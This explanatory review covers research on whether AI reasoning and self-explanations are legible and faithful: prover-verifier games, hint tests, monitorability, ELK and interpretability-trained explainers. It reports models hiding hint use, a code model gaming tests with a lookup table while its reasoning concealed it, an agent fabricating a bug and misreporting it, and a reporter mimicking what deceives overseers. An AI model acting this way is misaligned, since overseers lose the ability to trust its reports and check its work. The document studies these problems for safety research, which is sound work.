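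The finished R1 is less reliable evidence of how much the language reward lowered performance. It scored 79.8 per cent on the American competition, slightly more than R1-Zero, but 78.8 per cent on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, down from R1-Zero's 88.1. DeepSeek had also added example solutions and several other rewards, so the language reward may not explain either change. The reward also only measures which language the words are in, and reasoning entirely in English can still be hard to follow or untrue.

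### The legibility tax

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier OpenAI experiment that measured how well people could check a model's reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

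Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They judged solutions from before the reinforcement learning reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful. Some of the decline may come from length alone, since 45 seconds is not long to read a solution that works through a problem several times.

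To restore legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model (the "prover") alongside a much smaller model (the "verifier") that estimates whether a solution is correct. Half the time, they told the prover to be "helpful" and rewarded it for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. The rest of the time, they told it to be "sneaky" and rewarded it for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. They then trained a new verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. As the verifier gets better at rejecting wrong solutions, the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can identify as correct.

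After several rounds, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those from before the training, and the model was much more accurate than at the start. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two models' accuracies as 60 and 80 per cent respectively.

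The method also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions remained hard to read, and when it was 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the solutions, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee propose dividing the work between two models to avoid losing accuracy when solutions are made legible. They first train a solver only for correct answers. A second model, the translator, then rewrites each solution in a form that a verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, so the rewriting should not change the accuracy.

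In Kim and Lee's test on school mathematics, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent. A single model trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues' was right only 22.3 per cent of the time. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of separating the tasks. Kim and Lee note that the single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

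They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, but they observed that the text generally became shorter and better structured. The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which were 43 per cent of the total, so readers still need to be able to reject a bad proof.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it has the same final answer as the original. By that definition, 99.8 per cent of translations were faithful on new problems. The translator could still discard the solver's method and write a different proof of the same answer. That proof would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it would not explain how the solver reached it. Translation could therefore remove the legibility tax without narrowing the gap between capability and self-explanation.

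### Gibberish from a faulty server

In 2025, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models and reported more extreme illegibility. It found that R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into random words and nonsensical phrases, then gave perfectly coherent final answers. Illegibility increased with question difficulty and, among models trained in the same way, with model size. Cutting the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility reduced accuracy by 53 per cent, which suggested that the models were using the gibberish.

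For R1, the experiment used 100 difficult science questions with three responses to each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the reasoning for illegibility. The paper reported an average score of 4.30, with 29.4 per cent of the reasoning chains scoring above 7.

R1 is an open model, so many companies run copies of it. The paper's author, who posts as Jozdien, had used a copy run by Targon. Another researcher, who had usually found R1's reasoning fluent, suspected that this copy was faulty and, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran Jozdien's code on a copy run by Novita.

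| | Targon's copy | Novita's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the reasoning from Novita's copy scored above 5, and the three chains that scored 5 were convoluted or repetitive but not gibberish. Both companies seem to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so precision does not explain the difference.

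The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's copy was the faulty one. On the questions where its reasoning averaged 7 or more for illegibility, it got 78 per cent of answers wrong, compared with 48 per cent for Novita's copy. Selecting the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible exaggerates this difference, but Novita's copy was also more accurate overall.

Jozdien called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that faulty servers had contaminated the results, so the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jozdien also said that GPT-4o had given inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though this seemed to be a smaller problem. Testing the accuracy of each company's copy of the model beforehand would probably have revealed the fault.

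The finding that R1's reasoning was illegible therefore does not hold, which weakens the paper's general claims. Jozdien still finds the evidence that models make some use of illegible text interesting. Jozdien also thinks the results for Alibaba's model may depend less on the server, but is not confident of this. Illegible reasoning could also help a model even if legible reasoning would help it more, as Jozdien points out, and the rerun did not test this.

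The correction also does not explain why OpenAI's o3 uses words such as "vantage" and "marinade" strangely in its reasoning. OpenAI has not released o3's weights, so the cause cannot be a badly configured copy on another company's server.

### Deliberately producing illegible reasoning

If training for correct answers tends to produce a private language, researchers should be able to create one deliberately. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an attempt with two small models derived from R1. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how often a model chooses improbable tokens. At a high temperature, and with a bonus for unpredictable text, one model mixed fragments of computer code and text in unrelated scripts into its reasoning, while its accuracy on school mathematics stayed level or rose.

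The model's working was still readable between the fragments of nonsense. In a problem about saving for a phone, it subtracted a $240 trade-in from the $800 price and divided the remaining $560 by weekly earnings of $80. It seemed to have learned to ignore the nonsense. Little or no nonsense appeared at slightly lower temperatures or without the bonus.

The researchers also rewarded short responses, hoping the model would compress its reasoning. When they set a target of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its text to the required length. They found no good example of compressed reasoning that worked but was unreadable to people. These were small models solving fairly easy problems, so larger models might behave differently.

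Even when its reasoning contains no gibberish, a capable model may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models incomplete chains of thought from stronger ones and measured how well they could finish the task. Across 84,000 chains from 12 reasoning models, those from the highest-performing and the most efficient models helped least. But these models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that training for correct answers made their reasoning less helpful.

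### The hint test

A readable chain of thought can still leave out what produced the answer. Researchers often test for this by planting hints, as in the earlier tests of explanations, but here they check whether the reasoning written before the answer mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used the test on reasoning models and found that they often did not mention the hint. It also tracked how faithfulness changed during outcome-based reinforcement learning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, summarise this and a later study as finding that the reasoning often became more informative early in training, but that the gains then levelled off or reversed.

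*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) shows how training can teach a model to use a hint without teaching it to mention the hint. The model trained on arithmetic problems with hints, 75 per cent of which were correct, so it could get about that share of the answers right by always following the hint, even if its arithmetic was unreliable. During ordinary reinforcement learning, it followed wrong hints more and more often, while the rate at which it mentioned hints stayed low and unstable. Following the hint usually earned a reward, and mentioning it earned nothing extra. Four changes to the training procedure substantially raised the rate of mentions.

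*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so an omission is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a false statement. But in the arithmetic experiment, the hint was often the main reason for the answer, and reasoning that leaves out the main reason is misleading even if every sentence is true.

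### When the same training helps

Xiong and colleagues tested whether improvement during this training is general. They trained two small reasoning models on different kinds of questions, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. They then measured monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what is influencing a model's behaviour. For that, the reasoning must be both legible and faithful.

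The main tests used hints. A second language model read each chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers this model identified correctly, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it identified correctly. If it identifies 80 per cent of the influenced answers and 90 per cent of the uninfluenced ones, the score is 0.72. If it judges every answer to be influenced, the score is zero.

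| Training questions | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are slightly inflated because each is the best result within the first 300 steps. Even so, most of the improvement came early, and its size depended on the training questions. Training on instructions helped most at first, perhaps because they require a model to satisfy explicit constraints. A final stage of training on instructions raised monitorability even in models that had already trained on the other subjects.

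The correlation between task performance and monitorability was weak and sometimes negative, so the improvement in monitorability was not simply a by-product of capability. The smaller model's monitorability averaged 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely to learn consistent patterns of reasoning. Allowing longer responses during training slightly improved performance but lowered monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29.

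These results are evidence against the view that training for correct answers generally makes reasoning less faithful. They also agree with the rise Mayne and colleagues found in Olmo 3's explanations during post-training. But higher monitorability may not mean that a model relies more on its reasoning. As monitorability rose, the models' reasoning and answers depended more on the question, while the answers tended to depend less on the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could score well by attending closely to the question, including the hint, even if its written reasoning did not produce its answer.

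To check the hint test, researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and looked at whether the answer changed to match. In the larger model, this measure mostly rose and fell with monitorability, which supports the hint test. In the smaller model, the relationship varied more between subjects.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this dependence directly. They cut off a model's reasoning after each token and made it answer at once. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of its eventual answer after *k* tokens, and *T* is the full length of the reasoning, then:

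causal importance = average over *k* of *D*(*p*(*k*), *p*(*T*))

Here *D* measures the difference between two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. If the model is already as sure of its answer after the first few words as it is at the end, causal importance is close to zero, meaning the rest of the reasoning made little difference to the answer.

A second measure, sufficiency, is closer to legibility. The researchers remove the answer from the reasoning and ask another model to work out the answer from what remains, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning is sufficient if the other model reaches the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass without containing every step.

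Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of its written reasoning fell on 19 of them, and the sufficiency of that reasoning fell on 17. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out equations that it used and that others could check. When it had to manipulate tables of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

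The only group of tasks with reliable gains on both measures was the one where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well as training it with reasoning. This fits the earlier account of optimisation, because the reward improved the reasoning mainly where the model needed reasoning to answer correctly.

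When written reasoning has low causal importance, it is an explanation of a decision already made, with all the weaknesses of such explanations. It may still be accurate, since a model could settle on an answer and then correctly describe how it did so. Yu and colleagues could raise both measures by first training the model on a few good examples of reasoning, or by rewarding the measures directly.

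Reasoning can also become more useful while the model comes to depend on it less. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied models that look at a photograph, write about its quality and then score it. They measured how closely the ranking of the models' scores matched the ranking of human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then replaced the reasoning about each photograph with reasoning about a randomly chosen one.

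| Model | With its own reasoning | With reasoning about another image |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 7 billion parameters, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 32 billion parameters, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 32 billion parameters, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 |

Before training, the wrong reasoning ruined the scores, but after training the smaller model did almost as well with it as with its own reasoning. The trained model's reasoning still contained useful information, because giving it to the untrained model raised that model's agreement with people from 0.60 to 0.88. A reader could therefore learn a lot about the photograph from the reasoning and still be wrong to think that the score depended on it. The larger model continued to rely on its reasoning much more than the smaller one did, so the loss of dependence does not simply grow with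 model size.

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers publish less about their training. In September 2026, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially less monitorable than earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's architecture differs from a standard transformer, so training may not be the only cause of the decline.

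## What happens when explanations are themselves rewarded?

People who grade a system's explanations of its own answers usually can't see what caused those answers, so they reward explanations for being plausible. Rewarding self-explanations may therefore not stop them lagging behind capability, even if they lag because nothing in training rewards them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 when adding, but it had actually used parallel paths. Most graders would prefer that claim to a truer account because they add by carrying, so training on their grades would reinforce the false account. Similarly, rewarding written reasoning for looking acceptable can make it less informative, because a model can earn the reward by leaving out whatever a grader would object to.

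### Telling the truth or predicting the grader

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyse this difficulty through an imaginary example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend. In the example, an AI system operates the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

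Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and some might produce good footage only because a thief has left a fake diamond or tampered with the camera. If the predictor correctly predicts such footage, information about the theft must be somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a "reporter", which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in situations people can't follow.

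At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point where the diamond is. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and reports that belief.

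| Is the diamond there? | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, and people can tell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No, and people can tell | No | No | No |
| No, but a fake deceives people | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only cases like the first two, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Adding cases like the third makes matters worse if the fake deceives the people who label them. Suppose the labeller is wrong about 20 cases in 1,000. A perfect direct translator would match 980 of the labels and a perfect human simulator would match all 1,000, so training would favour the simulator.

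Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe one plausible situation in which it would fail. They do not claim that training would usually produce a human simulator. When the translator and the simulator have equal losses, the result depends on which one gradient descent finds more easily. It might find the translator, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening, or the simulator, if human reasoning is easier to reproduce than the translation.

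Their questions are about the outside world, and they deliberately set aside questions about what the system is trying to do. Getting a system to explain its own behaviour is probably harder. People can at least see whether a diamond is present in a simple situation, so some of their labels are reliable. When a system explains how it added 36 and 59, people may not know what actually produced the answer, even though the sum is easy, and their labels could favour the human simulator from the start.

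### Better labels from people

One way to separate the two reporters is to have a person operate the vault, try to deceive other people, and then label the result herself. If she exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, she knows the footage is false even if an onlooker would not think of that weakness. A reporter that imitates an ordinary onlooker would then lose reward. But a reporter that imitates an ideal onlooker, who checks for all hundred weaknesses, would do as well as the translator. It would fail only when the AI system exploited something people do not understand, such as an obscure physical effect in the transistors.

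AI assistants could help people understand more, for example by doing science with them, but Christiano and colleagues argue that people with this help might still be unable to keep up with a predictor trained on a similar budget. This is because it may cost much less to train a network to predict something than to train one to explain it. For example, a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might be far cheaper to train than a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

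Developers could also reward a property of the answers that they can check without knowing the truth. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A direct translator would have this property, but a human simulator could have it too, by using the internal state as a random seed to choose arbitrarily among the situations that a person would think compatible with the footage. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without reporting anything about it.

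According to *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, the core difficulty is learning how an AI system's model of the world corresponds to a person's. Human labels are only indirect evidence of that correspondence, so a more direct approach is to get labels from the system itself by experiment.

### Training on answers from interpretability

Li and colleagues used interpretability methods to produce the correct answers to three types of question about a model, then trained models to give those answers.

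- *What does this feature respond to?* An automatic procedure examines the text that activates an internal feature and writes a description, such as "city names".
- *What would happen if this internal activity were different?* The model completes "Paris is the capital of". The researchers replace part of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, and to what.
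- *What would happen without this part of the input?* The model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. The researchers remove the hint and record whether the answer changes, and to what.

Let *M* be the model under study, *q* a question about it, and *T*(*M*, *q*) the answer that the interpretability method gives. The training minimises

loss = −(average over *q* of log *p*(*T*(*M*, *q*) | *q*))

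where *p* is the probability that the model in training, the explainer, assigns to that answer. The loss is zero if the explainer is certain of the right answer, and it grows as the explainer gives that answer less probability. Models learn from ordinary text with the same kind of loss, but here the target words come from an experiment on the model instead of from a person's writing.

Before the training, Qwen3 8B got 9 per cent of the questions about hints exactly right. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer on 8.6 per cent of them, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that this happened in about half. After training, it got 83 per cent exactly right, compared with 58 per cent for a Llama model of the same size trained on the same facts about Qwen. On the questions about replaced activity, Qwen improved from 5 to 64 per cent, and Llama reached 54 per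 cent.

For the questions about features, Li and colleagues also tested whether a much larger model could explain Llama 3.1 8B better than Llama could explain itself. The first column of scores shows a judge's rating of how well the descriptions of new features matched the existing labels. The second shows how well descriptions of the model's ordinary activity, which was not part of the training, predicted where that activity would be strong. Both scores are out of 100.

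| Model explaining Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Ordinary activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor), trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained (best of five attempts) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The 70-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the small model on features and much worse on ordinary activity, despite being almost nine times as large. Its lighter form of fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference, because the small model did equally well with the lighter form.

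Li and colleagues attribute the small model's success to privileged access to its own internals. Yet the model's predecessor explained it just as well, so the explainer does not have to be the same model. Success seems to depend on the two having similar internal activity. The 70-billion-parameter model needed an extra component to convert the smaller model's activity into its own format. When this component started from random values instead of being trained separately first, the score for ordinary activity fell from 33.8 to 12.6.

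The success with hints may have the same simple explanation as Binder and colleagues' result, that the model silently works out the answer it would have given without the hint. Comparing the two answers would show that the hint mattered, but not how it changed the answer.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the explainer describes a frozen copy of itself from before the training. They chose this because they think explaining an existing model is more useful. It also keeps the labels valid, since labels describing the model in training could go out of date as its weights changed. A developer could use the frozen copy for tasks and the trained copy to explain it. But accurate explanations of the frozen copy would not show that the trained copy could accurately explain its own, slightly different computations.

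### Explanations built by deleting words

A cheaper experiment supplied the training data in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. The researchers had a model classify a text, then replaced one word at a time with a blank and measured the effect:

influence of a word = *p*(prediction | full text) − *p*(prediction | text without the word)

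For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the most influential word might be "hate". The researchers built explanations from this word in three styles. The first names the word, the second repeats the sentence with the word blanked out, and the third replaces it to change the prediction, as in "I love waking up early". They call these "pseudo-faithful" because they could not fully know why the model made its prediction.

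The researchers tested each explanation by editing the text as it indicated and checking whether the prediction changed. Changing a single word often isn't enough to change a prediction, so the scores look low even after training. On a sample of the sentiment data, removing the most influential word changed the 7-billion-parameter model's prediction only 34 per cent of the time. Removing the word the model chose changed it 12 per cent of the time before training and 30 per cent afterwards, which left little room for improvement.

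The improvement also carried over from one style of explanation to another. For example, a model that had learned to name the words that supported its prediction became better at changing those words to reverse the prediction. The first kind of explanation is a word that supports the prediction and the second is a sentence that contradicts it, so the model had probably learned something about which words mattered, and not just the format of the answers. However, models did not always improve at the style they were trained on. On a test of logical inference, the 13-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at changing its own prediction after training on that kind of explanation.

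As with the edited film reviews, better scores may partly reflect knowledge of language, since anyone could guess that "hate" makes a sentence negative.

### Changing how the model learns from the reward

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a training method that needs no labelled explanations. The model still receives a reward only for its result, but the researchers change how that reward adjusts its weights. They assume that information in the question can affect the answer either through the written reasoning or directly. The direct route lets a model use a hint without mentioning it, as in their arithmetic experiment.

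Of the four changes to the training, CoT Gradient was the most consistently successful. It lets only the tokens of the written reasoning contribute directly to the weight updates, so the model learns mainly by improving its reasoning. Another change stops the answer from drawing directly on the question during weight updates, so the question influences the answer mainly through the reasoning.

They also tested the changes on a task where the model could cheat. It had to repair faulty code and received a reward for passing tests it could see. It often wrote a lookup table that returned the expected result for each test, so it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. After ordinary reinforcement learning, its reasoning almost never revealed the lookup table. With three of the four changes, its reasoning revealed the table much more often, but the model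 still cheated.

The best evidence comes from a model trained on mathematics problems without hints, so it could not have learned to mention hints from examples. The researchers then gave it wrong hints. Training with CoT Gradient did not reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary problems or make it less likely to follow a wrong hint. But when it followed one, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90 per cent of the time by the looser of two measures. With ordinary training, both measures fell as training went on.

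Showing the hint in the reasoning only partly explains the answer. A reader who sees the hint's value there can reasonably suspect that it influenced the answer, but may not learn how much it mattered or why the model relied on it.

### Changing behaviour to fit the words

An explanation can also become more accurate because the behaviour changes to match it. Gurnee and colleagues tested a method of this kind, counterfactual reflection training, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They reasoned that if a model thinks with the same representations it uses to report its thoughts, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything.

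Researchers started Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 tasks and interrupted each at a random point with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they showed the model 20 principles from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and had it write a reflection applying the relevant ones to the task. They then trained the model to write the reflection without seeing the principles. The loss covered only the words of the reflection, so the model was not directly trained to carry out the task.

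In the tests, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. One test began partway through a task. An agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one by editing the code, and the model had to write the agent's progress report. A judge scored the reports from 0, for admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. In a second test, the model had instructions to deceive users, and its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

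The researchers then removed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" that had become more prominent among the representations the model could report. The trained model's fabrication score rose back to 0.22, while removing the same patterns from the untrained model left its score at 0.25. Training therefore seems to have lowered the fabrication score largely by adding concepts that the model could also have reported. On the deception test, removing the patterns reversed only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model more deceptive.

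If the trained model said it had admitted the fabrication because it cared about honesty, that explanation would be closer to the truth than before. But nobody compared the reflections with the causes of its behaviour during training, so a reflection could still be wrong about any particular action. The method also works only for behaviour that words can guide. Teaching Haiku to say that it carries the 1 would probably not make it add that way. Li and colleagues suggest reversing their own method in a similar way, so that a model learns to behave as its explanations say it does.

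### A reward for faithfulness that had no measurable effect

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded faithfulness more directly. Their model, Qwen3 8B, read part of a conversation among several people and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. It wrote out its reasoning first. The reward was

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

where "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. "Dependence" is 1 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut off partway, and 0 otherwise. A right decision therefore earned 1.3 if it depended on the complete reasoning and 1 if it did not, while a wrong decision earned nothing.

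The reward produced no measurable gain. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's decisions scored 0.536 before reinforcement learning, 0.520 after training for correctness alone and 0.549 after training with the added reward. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs with the same reward. Faithfulness tests also showed little change.

A control experiment revealed a flaw in the measure. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, which seemed to show that the model relied on what the reasoning said. But when Mendi and Bent replaced the missing part with meaningless filler of the same length, even more decisions changed. Without any reasoning, this model chooses to speak almost every time, and disturbing the reasoning in any way pushes it towards speaking. The measure mostly detected whether normal reasoning was present, and depended much less on its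 content. The content still had some influence, because keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions back towards the original ones.

A model could therefore have earned the extra reward the same way as the reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. The model's decisions would depend on its reasoning, but the reasoning would not have to explain them.

Mendi and Bent describe the result as a broader form of Goodhart's law. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because they also report that the training failed to raise the proxy itself. The failure may be partly due to the training method, which, like DeepSeek's, compares responses within a group. When all the responses in a group make the same wrong decision, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from them.

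After training with the added reward, the model's reasoning named the right kind of reason for speaking, such as correcting a factual error, 47 per cent of the time, up from 38 per cent. Mendi and Bent found little sign that the stated reason matched anything in the model's activity before it began to write, although a grader would have seen the increase as progress.

The choice of measure matters even when training works. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to prefer reasoning that scored well on one measure of faithfulness, then tested them on others. Some measures change the reasoning, for example by adding a mistake or substituting filler. Another makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

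When Sun and colleagues trained models on one of the measures that change the reasoning, another such measure improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About half would improve by chance if the training had no real effect. Training on the unlearning measure improved the other measures more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science and 23 of 25 on logic. This suggests that rewarding a measure that intervenes on the model itself is safer, though the models tested had no more than 8 billion parameters.

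### Who checks the checking method?

The more successful rewards for explanations came from experiments that could prove an explanation wrong. If Qwen's explanation is that a hint made no difference, researchers can test this by removing the hint. A human grader has no such test, so a false explanation can receive as high a reward as a true one. An experiment alone is not enough, however. Mendi and Bent also ran one, but cutting the reasoning short changed both its content and its form, and their reward did not separate the two effects.

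Even good experiments produce some bad labels. Li and colleagues had a person examine 100 feature descriptions that the judge had scored at zero. About 44 per cent of the zeros came from poor labels, and only about 27 per cent came from clear mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its label described technical computing terms, but the explainer's description, comparisons and contrasts, was correct.

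Measures of faithfulness need testing as well. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared several measures on two models that had followed hints. According to four other language models, one model acknowledged the hint in 89 per cent of cases and the other in 54 per cent. Yet a measure based on how much the answer shifted when the reasoning was removed rated the second model as more faithful. Training a model to score well on this measure might therefore make its reasoning less faithful.

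A person could correct the label for "rather than" because the pattern is easy to recognise. As models become more capable, more of their features may represent things that people have no words for, which would make the labels harder to check. Much of the checking already depends on other language models. In Li and colleagues' experiments, language models wrote the original labels and judged the explainer's descriptions. If the label and the judging model are wrong about a feature in the same way, the explainer can get a high score by repeating the mistake.

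The problem of the two reporters then returns in a different form, because an explainer might learn to predict the interpretability method's output, including its errors, instead of what the model does. Li and colleagues' explainer sometimes corrected its labels, which is evidence that it was not merely imitating them. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that in high-stakes cases people must always check a model's descriptions of itself with more rigorous methods.

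Developers can keep some checks out of the reward, as Mendi and Bent did with their measurements of internal activity. Developers can also plant a cause, such as a hint, and see whether the model reports it. But people can plant only causes they understand, so these tests, like the simple situations in the vault, cannot show whether a model would be as truthful about a cause that nobody else could recognise.

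## Must a highly capable system be hard to explain?

A trained system may be hard to explain because its task is so complicated that any good solution would be hard to describe. Or a simple solution may exist, but training found a complicated one. A better training method could fix the second problem but not the first. To tell the two causes apart, researchers can compare two systems that do the same task equally well. If one is much easier to explain, the task can't be what makes the other hard to explain.

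Most of this research concerns what outsiders can understand about a system, but it is also relevant to how well a system can explain itself. One sentence can accurately describe how a system adds numbers if it uses the same method everywhere, but no short description will be accurate if it uses dozens of methods in different contexts.

### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a point's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour for that point. Running the network on every point produces the picture. The researchers could also draw any unit's activity as a picture, which let them see how each network builds up the skull.

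The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then mutated the networks that produced them, sometimes adding units or connections, to make the next generation. The site set no target. To make the comparison network, the researchers rearranged the original into regular layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to match the skull at every point.

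The two pictures look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's layers contain irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight only distorted the picture.

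Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could do, such as drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated things.

The task did not require this tangled structure, since the evolved network draws the same skull without it. Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters most. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like a skull, so later features built on the symmetry. Gradient descent was used to match the final image directly, and the network learned the two halves separately. The breeding algorithm alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because earlier researchers found that the same algorithm produced much more bloated networks when given a Picbreeder image as a fixed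 target.

Picbreeder's visitors also judged only what the networks produced, so selecting on outputs does not always produce a tangled network. The visitors selected over many generations, and a network whose mutations usually ruined the picture would have left few interesting descendants, so their choices indirectly favoured networks that were easy to modify. Thompson, by contrast, evolved his circuit to maximise a single fixed score.

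### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues analysed only three pictures in depth. Training a network on one skull also does little to make it learn what skulls have in common. Training it on thousands might make it represent their symmetry once and reuse it, but the researchers only suggest this experiment and did not run it. They did test whether the trained network had an order that looking at single units would miss. They still found disorder when they divided up its activity in other ways and when they changed many weights at once.

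Their evidence about large models comes mostly from inconsistent answers. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but said that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made ten animals. GPT-4 got such questions right. It may have acquired a single way of counting, or several that all work, and we can't tell which from its answers.

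Studies of the internals of larger models suggest that they are not fractured throughout. Claude 3.5 Haiku reused an addition feature when it read a journal citation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a single representation of France for several kinds of question. But Kumar and colleagues cite how Haiku adds as a sign of fracture, because it relies partly on a rough estimate instead of one general procedure. A model may reuse its parts in many contexts and still combine them into a patchwork of methods.

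Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to persist where training data are scarce, such as at the frontier of science. If they are right, a model's methods would be hardest to describe in the work people are least able to check. Nobody has yet measured this in a large model.

### Removing most of the connections

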